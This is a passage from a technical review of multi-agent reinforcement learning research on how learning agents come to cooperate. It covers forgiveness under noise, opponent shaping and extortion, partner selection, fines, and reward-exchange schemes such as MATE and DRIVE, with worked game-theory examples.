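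Morri and colleagues limited RQA to two players because a defection can then come from only one partner, and retaliation affects only that partner. In a five-player Cleanup game, an agent that stopped cleaning to punish one free-rider would also reduce the apples available to the three other players, who might treat the retaliation as a defection.

### Telling a mistake from intent

All of these rules tolerate some defection, whatever its cause. The agent in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) estimates the cause. In the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's intended move flips with probability ε, so a player that means to cooperate sometimes defects. The agent is given ε and keeps an estimate p of the probability that its partner intends to cooperate again after mutual cooperation.

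If a partner intends to cooperate with probability p = 0.9 and takes the opposite action by mistake with probability ε = 0.1, a single defection is equally likely to be a mistake (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) or intended (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09).

Looking at several rounds together gives the agent more evidence. Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations for k defections in h rounds. Either the partner intended to cooperate every time, which has a prior probability of pʰ, or it intended to defect every time, which receives all the remaining probability. The agent attributes the defections to mistakes if the first explanation is more likely, which holds for k up to

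k* = ⌊½(h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε))⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For five rounds with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1:

- p⁵ is 0.59, so the prior odds in favour of cooperative intent are 0.59/0.41, or 1.44, and their logarithm is 0.37.
- (1 − ε)/ε is 9, and its logarithm is 2.20.
- ½(5 + 0.37/2.20) is 2.58, which rounds down to 2.

The agent forgives two defections in five rounds but not three, because the probability that the partner meant to cooperate throughout falls from about 93 per cent after two to about 14 per cent after three.

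The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that only two explanations are possible. If the partner instead decides afresh in each round and means to cooperate 90 per cent of the time, each observed defection is as likely to be intended as accidental, and the chance that two defections were both accidents is at most one in four. Mahadew and Shock report that such mixed behaviour lowers the threshold by at most one defection. With these values, however, after one defection in five rounds the probability that the partner meant to cooperate in every round is 48 per cent, just under one half, so the threshold drops from two to zero.

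Accurate inference did not always protect cooperation. When two of these agents played each other, they both cooperated in about 80 per cent of rounds at an error rate of 5 per cent, 60 per cent at 10 per cent and 25 per cent at 15 per cent. They could forgive two defections in five rounds at all three error rates, but p, which each agent learned from experience, fell from 0.95 to 0.91 to 0.76. When one agent mistakes an accidental defection for a deliberate one and retaliates, its own defection is deliberate. Its partner correctly infers this, lowers its own estimate of p and retaliates too.

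Against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, the agents' cooperation declined without a sudden collapse. Slower learning also helped in preliminary runs with a 5 per cent error rate, where pairs that updated their model of the partner every 50 rounds cooperated 82 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for pairs that updated it every 5 rounds. As with the Q-learners in the previous section, slow updates probably keep a few accidental defections from changing the agent's policy.

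A partner that is still learning creates a similar problem, because it may defect while exploring. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020), an agent tests whether its partner is learning to cooperate. After each 20-step episode, the agent compares how well two models fit the partner's recent actions. In the first model, the partner is learning to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and explores at an unknown rate. The second model can fit any behaviour. If the second fits clearly better, the agent spends the next episode trying to minimise the partner's reward. It also announces the punishment so another agent of the same kind does not mistake it for a defection.

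Clifton and Riché also built an opponent that simulated this test and defected only when it predicted that it would escape detection. It ended up cooperating in both the prisoner's dilemma and Coins. This result is encouraging, but the agent's test assumed the learning algorithm its cooperative partners used. A partner that learned to cooperate by another method might fail it.

### When cooperation cannot be seen

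Reciprocity becomes much harder when an agent cannot tell whether its partner has cooperated. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies this in a grid world with two agents, two locked doors and a single key. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. Both doors can open only if the first agent to use the key then drops it for the other. An agent sees only the nine cells around it, so when it finds the key it cannot tell whether its partner left it there or never had it.

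Agents gain nothing by keeping the key, so this task is not a social dilemma. Even so, all nine learning algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tried opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Most of the algorithms designed for multi-agent cooperation almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Including each agent's own previous action in its observations helped the simplest policy-gradient agents, probably because they could then connect the shared reward to having dropped the key earlier. Their success still varied widely, and the more elaborate algorithms tested with the same information still failed.

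An agent that stops sharing in such a task may have no incentive to defect and may just have failed to learn that sharing increases its reward. If the key stops appearing, a partner using a rule like amTFT's has no observed action to evaluate. A partner using a rule based on past rewards would detect the loss, but it would respond the same way whether the agent had kept the key, dropped it out of sight or never found it.

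## Agents that learn to influence how a partner learns

Unlike an independent learner, an agent that uses opponent shaping takes its partner's learning into account and acts to steer that learning in its own favor. The "opponent" can be a partner worth cooperating with. Like amTFT and RQA agents, a shaping agent can lead a self-interested learner to cooperate, but it has to discover reciprocity through training instead of following a hand-written rule for switching between policies.

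### One learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues called their method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let V₁ be the agent's expected discounted reward and V₂ its partner's. Both depend on the agent's parameters θ₁ and the partner's parameters θ₂. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's expected next learning step. LOLA assumes that the partner is an independent learner, so Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the partner's learning rate. Because V₂ depends on θ₁ as well, the agent can alter this step by changing its own policy. Its update is

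change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the agent's own learning rate. The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much the agent's policy affects the partner's incentive to make that change.

The donation game shows why this favours tit-for-tat. Suppose the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds whatever the agent does, and learns only by changing y. With p and q as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, the partner's payoff changes with y at a rate of b(p − q) − c, so a higher p strengthens the partner's incentive to cooperate and a higher q weakens it. The agent's payoff rises with y at a rate of b − c(p − q). The shaping term is therefore ηb(b − c(p − q)) for p and its negative for q.

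With b = 3, c = 1, η = 0.1, and p, q and y all at 0.5, ordinary learning lowers both p and q at a rate of 0.5. Shaping adds 0.9 to the rate for p and subtracts 0.9 from the rate for q, so p rises at a rate of 0.4 and q falls at a rate of 1.4. The agent becomes more willing to return cooperation and much less willing to forgive. If η were below about 0.056, p would fall too, so shaping makes the agent more willing to return cooperation here only if the partner learns fast enough.

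Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a step in the game where independent learners averaged −1.98, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. When they had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. Foerster and colleagues report that 81 per cent of LOLA agents with exact gradients played tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8 per cent of independent learners. If a fifth of the independent pairs had cooperated, their average would have risen to about −1.8, so the 20.8 per cent cannot be the share of pairs that cooperated. This makes the rewards easier to interpret than the percentages.

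When a LOLA agent was paired with an independent learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and its partner earned −1.54. Both earned more than agents did when two independent learners were paired, but the LOLA agent gained more. An agent earned more with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever method its partner used.

LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in Coins, where about 80 per cent of the coins they collected were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer their partner's policy from its actions. However, Zhao and colleagues later found errors in the original program, including one that settled every tie over a coin in favour of the red agent, and described those results as irreproducible.

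Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other, because each assumes that its partner is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped itself. COLA instead learns update rules that are consistent with each other. An earlier method, stable opponent shaping, combines LOLA with a rule with stronger convergence guarantees, as *LOQA* (2024) explains.

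### Making the update depend on behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also pointed out that LOLA may update two neural networks with different parameters very differently, even if they choose every action with the same probabilities, because it measures the size of a step by the change in parameters. This affects what the agents learn as well as how fast they learn it. In a game with b = 2c, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat when they had a separate parameter for each outcome of the previous round. When they used neural networks instead, their average probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation was only 0.41.

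Proximal LOLA (POLA) instead measures the change in behaviour. At each update, the agent looks for the policy that would earn it the most after its partner's next update, minus a penalty for how far its own action probabilities have moved. It assumes that the partner updates in the same way. In the ideal version, two networks with the same behaviour always receive equivalent updates. Solving this exactly is usually impractical, so POLA approximates it with many small steps, which require far more simulated play than LOLA does.

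With POLA, the neural networks' average probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation rose to 0.99. POLA agents also cooperated much more consistently than LOLA agents, both when their networks could remember the whole game and in a corrected version of Coins.

### Longer horizons

LOLA accounts for only one update to the partner's policy, so it can miss strategies that lower reward now and change that policy only after many updates. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. At each move, the agent chooses its policy for the next episode, and its reward for the move is what it earns in that episode. Training on this longer game can favour giving up reward early to make the partner more cooperative later.

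*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends shaping to language models, describes SHAPER as simplifying this design to a single recurrent network. Meulemans and colleagues take a similar approach in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Both methods rely on the agent's own history, so they do not need a model of how the partner learns.

Advantage Alignment is closer to explicit reciprocity. It uses each player's advantage, a measure of how much better a step's actions are for that player than its average prospects at that point. For two players, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the agent's own advantage A₁ at step t with

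A₁(t) + βγ · [sum over earlier steps k of γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where β sets the strength of shaping. If recent steps have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive and training favours actions that benefit the partner. A defection by the partner lowers the sum, and if it becomes negative, training favours actions that harm the partner. The effect fades over time. With γ = 0.96, a defection loses half its weight in about 17 steps, so forgiveness is in effect part of the formula.

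Some of these methods are hard to reproduce. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several of them for a tournament. No code was available for Advantage Alignment's published result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and none of their six attempts reproduced it.

### Extortion

A shaping agent can get more than an equal share of the gains. Extortion, a strategy Press and Dyson described in 2012, makes cooperating the partner's best reply but gives the extortioner most of the benefit.

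In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent can extort its partner by never cooperating after the partner defects and cooperating only half the time after the partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates earns 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 a round, more than the 0 it would earn by always defecting. The extortioner earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, more than the 2 it would earn from mutual cooperation. It could cooperate only slightly more than one-third of the time after the partner cooperates, and the partner would still earn more by cooperating than by defecting. This works only if the partner adapts, since a partner that always defects cannot be extorted.

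Lee and colleagues produced extortion by training an update rule called DUOS. After every match of 20 rounds, the rule uses the agent's own record of the match to adjust its policy. It has no access to the partner's policy, rewards or learning method. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 3 a round for mutual cooperation, and a lone defector scored 5. After 50 matches against an independent learner, the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4 per cent of rounds and the learner in 92.9 per cent. The DUOS agent averaged 3.96 a round and the learner 0.90.

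Lee and colleagues then repeated the matches using the DUOS agent's final policy from the start, without further updates. The learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The agent had therefore obtained its partner's cooperation by changing its policy as the partner learned, whereas the extortioner in the donation game uses one fixed strategy.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues argue that extortion can nevertheless lead to mutual cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, summarise their account in three steps:

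1. The best way to play against an independent learner is to extort it, so training with such partners draws an agent away from permanent defection.
2. When two agents capable of extortion meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more.
3. Agents therefore need a mixed population, in which independent learners teach them to extort and other shaping agents turn extortion into cooperation.

The donation game partly supports the second step. If two copies of the extortioner described above meet, each cooperates after only half of the other's cooperative moves and never after a defection, so cooperation soon dies out. But each one's probability of cooperating is 0.5 higher after cooperation than after defection, and a gap of more than 1/3 makes cooperating worthwhile. If both learn independently in small steps, p and q rise until the gap shrinks to 1/3, when each cooperates in about 32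 per cent of rounds. Mutual extortion therefore pushes the pair towards cooperation, but ordinary learning in this simple model stops well short of full cooperation.

The tournament results also suggest that extortioners need further training together. M-FOS and SHAPER had each trained only against independent learners. When they played each other after training, they earned 1.42 and 1.35 a round, less than half the reward for mutual cooperation.

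DUOS agents, in contrast, cooperated with copies of themselves in 93.4 per cent of rounds. They had played with copies throughout training, and in those games Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of their rewards. This gave the agents a direct incentive to learn mutual cooperation, so the result is weak evidence that selfish extortioners would learn to cooperate without reward averaging.

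Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce the mixed-population training of Meulemans and colleagues, but failed. Their version scored 0.035 on a measure where they had set 0.5 as the passing score. They had no released code to work from, so the failure may be due to their reconstruction. Still, the third step needed independent support, and this attempt did not provide it.

### Partners of unknown identity

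Weis and colleagues provide some of that support, using a much simpler method. They argue that an agent with a memory can adapt to its partner within an episode, which makes it open to extortion, and that it learns to extort others through slower changes to its parameters. In their view, agents therefore need neither special update rules nor a division into fast independent learners and slow shaping agents.

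Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learning agent used a recurrent network that could draw on the whole history of the game. It played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with a memory of one round. Every fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Nothing told the agent which kind of partner it had. (A known final round normally undermines cooperation, but Weis and colleagues judged that networks this small would treat 100 rounds much like an open-ended game.)

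Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms: advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and their own Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the observations, actions and rewards in a game. When choosing a move, a PPI agent uses this network to simulate 15 more rounds and makes the more rewarding action somewhat more likely. They then retrained the network on the resulting games, over 30 phases.

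With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over ten random seeds. Two variations of the experiment both ended in mutual defection:

- In one, the agents knew who their partner was. They received a fixed strategy's exact probabilities at the start of the episode, or a marker if the partner was another learner.
- In the other, the agents trained only against another learner, without any fixed strategies. For PPI, Weis and colleagues also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so this version changed two things at once.

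The first variation is more informative because its agents met the same range of partners as before and still defected against each other, so variety alone was not enough to produce cooperation. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate policy for that case without working out how its partner behaves. If that policy ignores the partner's moves, the partner gains nothing by cooperating, and both agents are in the same position as ordinary independent learners.

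An agent that doesn't know who its partner is must judge it by its moves. Defecting is the best reply to most random strategies. If the partner responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating is worthwhile when it raises the partner's probability of cooperating next by more than 1/2, assuming that each act of cooperation gives the other player b = 2 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator. Only one in eight such strategies meets this condition. But if the partner responds like tit-for-tat, the best reply is to cooperate. A learner can therefore induce its partner to cooperate by reciprocating, or extort it by reciprocating only as much as needed to keep it cooperating.

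Weis and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism one stage at a time. Agents that trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply within an episode. They then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 available from mutual cooperation. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9, still more than its partner earned.

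In the last stage, two extortioners trained against each other. PPI agents became more cooperative within each episode, and later training reinforced the change. A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they fell back into mutual defection. These reversals weaken the evidence for the second step. The full mixed population may be more stable because agents that keep meeting unfamiliar fixed strategies have to stay adaptive, which leaves them open to a partner's influence.

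In these results, training with diverse partners helps because it makes an agent responsive to its partner. This is a more specific reason for diversity than the general need for experience that Du and colleagues describe. But when Lee and colleagues continued training DUOS with a wider range of partners, including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and agents trained to exploit it, its average score in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed, from 2.16 to 2.18, although it became much harder to exploit in a game of pure conflict. Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a few moves can reveal a great deal about a partner's strategy. In Cleanup or Harvest, an agent would have to infer the same information from movements that it often cannot see.

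### After a defection

The best reply to a permanent defector is to defect, so an agent that learns to find best replies within an episode will stop cooperating with such a partner. Zhao and colleagues observed this in POLA agents that could remember the whole game. The agents almost always cooperated with each other, but against a scripted permanent defector they mostly defected and earned close to 0, the best available result. They did the same in Coins against a scripted agent that took every coin it could reach.

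Recovery after a single lapse is a different matter, and Weis and colleagues did not report a test of it. None of their experiments forces one of two cooperating learners to defect once and then lets it resume its own policy. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test either, but they published their agents' average probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round, which allow a rough prediction. For b = 2c they were:

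| Agents | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, separate parameters | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| POLA, separate parameters | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The first row is tit-for-tat, so a single lapse between two of these LOLA agents would start alternating defections that neither agent would end by forgiving. This is predictable from the LOLA update, which lowers forgiveness as strongly as it raises the willingness to return cooperation.

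Two POLA agents with the neural-network averages would do better. After a lapse, they would return to mutual cooperation before reaching mutual defection about 82 per cent of the time, and would reach one or the other in about two rounds. In the remaining 18 per cent, they would probably stay in mutual defection for a long time, because each agent cooperates only 2 per cent of the time after mutual defection. With separate parameters, they would return to mutual cooperation first about 68 per cent of the time, and would take about nine rounds to reach either outcome. These figures assume that every agent plays the average policy, but an average of 0.45 could also come from some agents that nearly always forgive and others that never do.

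The agents that Weis and colleagues trained are harder to predict, because their behaviour depends on the whole history of the game. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent has seen many times how its partner responds to cooperation, but never what the partner does after defecting. If the partner then defects, the agent must rely on what usually followed such a defection in training. It would have had little reason to forgive most of the random fixed strategies it met there, but other learners might have returned to cooperation if it forgave them. Its response would therefore depend on how well it could tell from the earlier rounds whether its partner was a learner or a fixed strategy.

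## Leaving, punishing or paying a partner

When its partner defects, an agent that can only cooperate or defect risks exploitation if it cooperates and a run of retaliation if it defects. Researchers have given learning agents other options, such as leaving for a new partner, fining the defector or paying others to cooperate. All three can raise overall cooperation, but they differ in whether the defector starts cooperating again or the other agents carry on without it.

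### Choosing a partner by its last move

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let Q-learners choose whom to play. The game was the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. In every round, each agent saw every other agent's last move and picked a partner, which could not refuse. The two then played once.

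When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect every time. Agents that could choose their partners also began by defecting. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated and exploit them. Cooperators then learned to retaliate, and by 15,000 episodes most encounters ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit-for-tat.

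Cooperation got started because other agents picked cooperators more often, so cooperators played more rounds. Raising every payoff by 1 probably helped. A cooperator that met a defector earned 0, instead of the −1 it would earn in the ordinary donation game, so being picked never lowered its total. Adding a constant to every payoff matters only when some agents play more often than others, as popular agents did here.

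Because others see only an agent's last move, a defector can clear its record by picking a partner and cooperating once while that partner retaliates. The partner then has a defection on its own record. Anastassacos and colleagues found that this made tit-for-tat players less likely to be picked, and that unconditional cooperators, which never retaliate, earned the most at one stage of training. If every agent played tit-for-tat, a single defection could spread through the population indefinitely, with B retaliating against A, C against B, and so on, whereas an unconditional cooperator would end the chain.

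### Leaving for a stranger

Agents often know nothing about a new partner. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied this case with 20 Q-learners and Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either partner could leave, which returned both to a pool to be randomly rematched. Each agent had one policy for its first round with a partner and another for later rounds, when it could respond to the partner's last move.

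Within about 100 episodes, agents learned to defect against every new partner. If new partners cooperated in the first round, an agent could earn 5 by defecting, leave before its partner retaliated, and repeat this with someone who didn't know what it had done. Some agents learned to do almost exactly this, leaving after the first round only if their partner had cooperated.

These opening defections also made later cooperation possible. An agent that leaves can expect its next partner to defect, so it has a reason to stay and see whether its current partner starts cooperating. In later rounds, agents gradually learned Out-for-Tat, a rule of staying with cooperators and leaving defectors. Once this rule had spread, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat became more common than defection in those rounds. Cooperation levelled off at about 75 per cent after 5 million episodes, whereas randomly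 matched agents learned to defect.

A single opening defection is barely enough to deter an agent from exploiting its partner and leaving. If every partner defects in the first round and cooperates from then on, an agent that defects for two rounds with each partner and then leaves earns 1 and then 5. Its average of 3 per round equals the reward for mutual cooperation. Over a 20-round episode it earns 60, while each member of a pair that stays together earns 58. Russell and colleagues note that an opening this short supports no cooperative equilibrium in the two-player version of the game, where a fixed rule sends the players back to the start after a deviation.

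In the larger population, tit-for-tat players probably limit what exploiters earn. They copy the opening defection in the second round, so an exploiter earns 1 from them instead of 5. But two tit-for-tat players that both opened with defection would keep defecting until one of them cooperated by chance, so the population also needs agents that forgive the opening defection.

When agents could learn a third policy, for the third round onwards, most defected in the first two rounds. This would deter a serial exploiter more strongly, since its average reward would fall to about 2.3. But cooperation reached only about 60 per cent. Russell and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of strategies and frequent changes of partner made it harder for agents to learn which behaviour led to lasting rewards.

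By the end of training, cooperators had mostly paired up with each other, and defectors could exploit only other defectors. Leaving preserved cooperation among the rest of the population but did not restore it with the defector. Out-for-Tat also leaves a cooperator that defects once by mistake, and both agents then probably face at least one round of defection from a new partner. Russell and colleagues leave open whether longer policies would cope better with such errors. Leaving also does little for agents that cannot cooperate with a new partner, like many of those in the Trading Game.

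### Why partners have to differ

Leaving a defector helps only if the next partner is likely to be better. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) makes this condition exact. Each agent in the model cooperates with the same probability whatever its partner does, so it cannot reciprocate. A fixed rule keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. The payoffs are again those of a donation game with a constant added.

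In an episode of two rounds, an agent that defects in the first gets a random partner in the second. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if that partner cooperated too, and a partner that has cooperated once is more likely than average to do so again. Cooperating therefore raises the chance of meeting cooperation in the second round. The increase equals σ², the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. Since cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, its total advantage over defecting is

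bσ² − 2c.

If all agents are alike, σ² is zero and keeping a partner has no value, because any replacement would behave the same way. The variance is greatest, at 1/4, when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. Even then, partner selection can make cooperation worthwhile in two rounds only if b > 8c, although the paper states the weaker condition b > 4c. With b = 3 and c = 1, it could not. Longer episodes relax the condition, because a good partner is worth more the longer it stays.

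The simulations used 1,000 agents with b = 3 and c = 0.1. With these values, the variance has to exceed about 0.067. In the main simulation the variance started at only 0.05, but a cluster of cooperators still formed, probably because randomness in learning added the rest. When all agents started with the same probability of 0.5, a higher learning rate, which makes agents drift further apart, was enough to produce a group of cooperators.

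The opposite rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, worked equally well. Under that rule, a defector risks being stuck with another defector, while an agent that cooperates always gets a new partner. Under both rules, the population split into a group that nearly always cooperated and one that nearly always defected. As in the population of Q-learners, the defectors did not return to cooperating.

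### Retaliation in a group

Leaving is often impossible in a group that shares a resource, and retaliation there also hurts other contributors, as in the earlier example from Cleanup. For a simpler example of this harm, suppose each of five agents can give up 1 point to produce 3 points, which all five share equally. If everyone contributes, each earns 2 points. If one agent stops, it earns 2.4 and the others earn 1.4.

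If one of the four remaining contributors retaliates by withholding its contribution, the defector's reward falls by 0.6, to 1.8. But the three agents still contributing also lose 0.6 each, so they bear three-quarters of the damage. The retaliating agent gains 0.4, the same as it would gain from ordinary free-riding. If the others retaliate in turn, all contributions stop.

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that defection in both Cleanup and Harvest affects everyone through the shared environment and carries no penalty for any particular agent. Agents in Harvest can target a particular rival with their beam, but in the group of 12 that Phan and colleagues trained, ordinary learners increasingly used it to keep the apples for themselves.

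### Fining a defector

An agent can fine only the defector while continuing to cooperate. In the donation game with c = 1, defecting saves an agent 1 per round, so a fine of 3 would make defecting unprofitable if the agent expected to be fined more than a third of the times it defected.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested fines in populations of five Q-learners, who played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs that stayed together for ten rounds. With direct punishment, each player could fine its partner after every round. With third-party punishment, randomly chosen outsiders could fine the players instead. Each agent also had a public reputation, which rose when it cooperated or fined a defector and fell when it defected or fined a cooperator. In some populations, agents used these reputations to choose their partners.

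Each fine took 3 from the target and 10 from the punisher, who received a refund if the target had defected. When the refund was 7, the punisher still lost 3 by fining a defector, and no population learned to punish or cooperate. When the refund was 12, the punisher gained 2, and every population learned to cooperate.

The failure with the smaller refund is second-order free-riding. Everyone benefits when defectors are fined, but each agent does better by leaving the expense of fining to others. Dasgupta and Musolesi had thought that a better reputation, and the better partners it could attract, might make up for this expense, but they did not. The successful populations depended on an environment that decided which fines were deserved and paid agents to impose them. These populations are good evidence that learning agents will enforce a rule when they are paid to, but not that they will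 do so at their own expense.

Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and populations that used both cooperated most and learned fastest. But direct punishment led to the highest total reward, especially when agents could choose their partners. At first, agents often fined cooperators, which reduced the rewards of both. Populations with direct punishment went through a long period of defection, which gave them plenty of practice in fining defectors. With third-party punishment, cooperation spread so early that agents probably saw too few defectors to learn to tell them from cooperators, and they went on fining some cooperators.

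Late in training, cooperation kept rising and falling slightly when agents used direct punishment and could not choose partners. As defectors became rarer, agents had fewer profitable fines to impose, so they punished less and free-riding returned. Fining then became profitable again, and cooperation recovered. Partner selection smoothed out these cycles, probably because it gave agents another reason to protect their reputations. All these recoveries happened while the agents were still learning.

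### Paying for cooperation

Payments can also give a defector a reason to cooperate without ending the partnership. Phan and colleagues call their method Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE). It adds three operations to every step of a game:

1. An agent checks whether its reward and its new situation are together at least as good as it had expected. If so, it sends a token worth 1 to each nearby agent.
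2. Each recipient makes the same check on its own situation, counting the token as part of its reward. It sends back 1 if the result is satisfactory and −1 if it is not.
3. The first agent adds the largest token it has received and the smallest response to its own reward.

Because only the smallest response counts, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise a defector. An agent loses no reward by sending a token, so the exchange creates extra reward and changes the game the agents are playing.

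In Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, the payments are differences between the agents' rewards instead of fixed tokens. This method, called DRIVE, and MATE both remove the incentive to defect. Applied to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the paper's formulas give these payoffs to the agent:

| Agent's move | Partner's move | Original payoff | MATE, token of 1 | DRIVE |
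|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With MATE, an agent whose partner cooperates earns more by cooperating than by defecting, and an agent whose partner defects earns the same either way. With DRIVE, cooperating earns more in both cases. Neither method teaches agents to respond to defection as tit-for-tat does. The payments enter the rewards agents learn from, but the policies do not observe them, so once an agent's policy is frozen, payments can no longer change how it behaves after a defection.

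MATE's effect depends heavily on the size of its tokens. In a four-player version of Coins, agents with smaller tokens behaved more like ordinary selfish learners. With larger tokens, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move away so that it could collect the coins alone. In Harvest, agents with very large tokens could earn more by rewarding each other for doing nothing than by picking apples.

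### Agents that break the payment protocol

Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that broke the rules. In one version, it took no part in the token exchange and learned only from its own rewards. In another, it sent no tokens but still received them. In a third, it ignored the responses to its own tokens, so the others could not penalise it. In four-player Coins, all three versions reduced cooperation, and complete refusal reduced it most, but the group still cooperated more than ordinary learners did. In Harvest with 12 agents, none had a noticeable effect.

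Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to communication. Every agent in Coins exchanged tokens with all the others, while agents in Harvest exchanged them only with those nearby. Harvest also had one rule-breaker among 12 agents, compared with one among four in Coins, which may explain part of the result. More importantly, the rule-breaker was present from the start of training, so the test shows that cooperation can develop despite an agent that evades the payments, but not that established cooperation survives when an agent stops following the rules.

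### When the size of rewards changes

A fixed token can fail even if all agents follow the protocol. If every payoff in the donation game were ten times larger and the token stayed at 1, an agent would earn 29 by defecting against a cooperator and only 22 by cooperating. DRIVE avoids this problem because its payments grow with the rewards. It also doesn't need weights chosen in advance, unlike methods that make agents averse to inequality.

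In DRIVE, an agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

DRIVE is lenient towards a single lapse because it uses an average. Suppose an agent defects once after a long period of mutual cooperation and earns 3. Its partner's average is still about 2, so the difference is about −1 and the defector ends up with about 2, as if it had cooperated. If the defection continues, the partner's average falls towards −1, the difference approaches −4, and the defector's reward falls to −1, which makes lasting defection unprofitable.

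Altmann and colleagues trained agents while rewards grew steadily, shrank, jumped in steps or oscillated. Cooperation under MATE declined in most of these experiments, sometimes below the level of ordinary learners. The first three kinds of change had little effect on DRIVE. With oscillating rewards, its agents cooperated less whenever rewards came close to zero but quickly recovered. With fixed rewards, the two methods performed about equally well in the larger games.

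DRIVE still relies on defectors to follow its protocol. A defector that doesn't report its reward can avoid the penalty, at least for a while, although Altmann and colleagues argue that it gains no stable advantage because it also gives up the benefits of the exchange. An agent that reports false differences is more dangerous. DRIVE uses the lowest response, which lets a single exploited agent affect the outcome in a large group but also lets a single dishonest neighbour penalise a cooperator.

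Whether penalties reach a defector also depends on the structure of the communication network. Altmann and colleagues show that they do if the agents that follow the protocol form a dominating set, meaning that every agent outside the set has at least one neighbour in it. One compliant agent at the centre of a star-shaped network is enough, but in a long chain at least a third of the agents have to comply and be in the right places.

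## Rewards that count other agents' outcomes

MATE and DRIVE adjust an agent's reward by amounts its neighbours send, so the agents must keep exchanging messages. A designer can instead include other agents' outcomes directly in the reward an agent learns from. If that reward rises when a partner does well, or falls when the two earn unequal amounts, cooperating can become the agent's best choice even in a single round of the donation game. The choice of formula also affects what the agent does when its partner defects.

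### What the added term rewards

Multi-agent researchers call a term of this kind an intrinsic motivation, and call the reward from the game itself extrinsic. The learning algorithm receives the sum of the two and treats it like any other reward. "Intrinsic" means only that the term comes from the designer's formula rather than the game, not that the agent values cooperation for its own sake.

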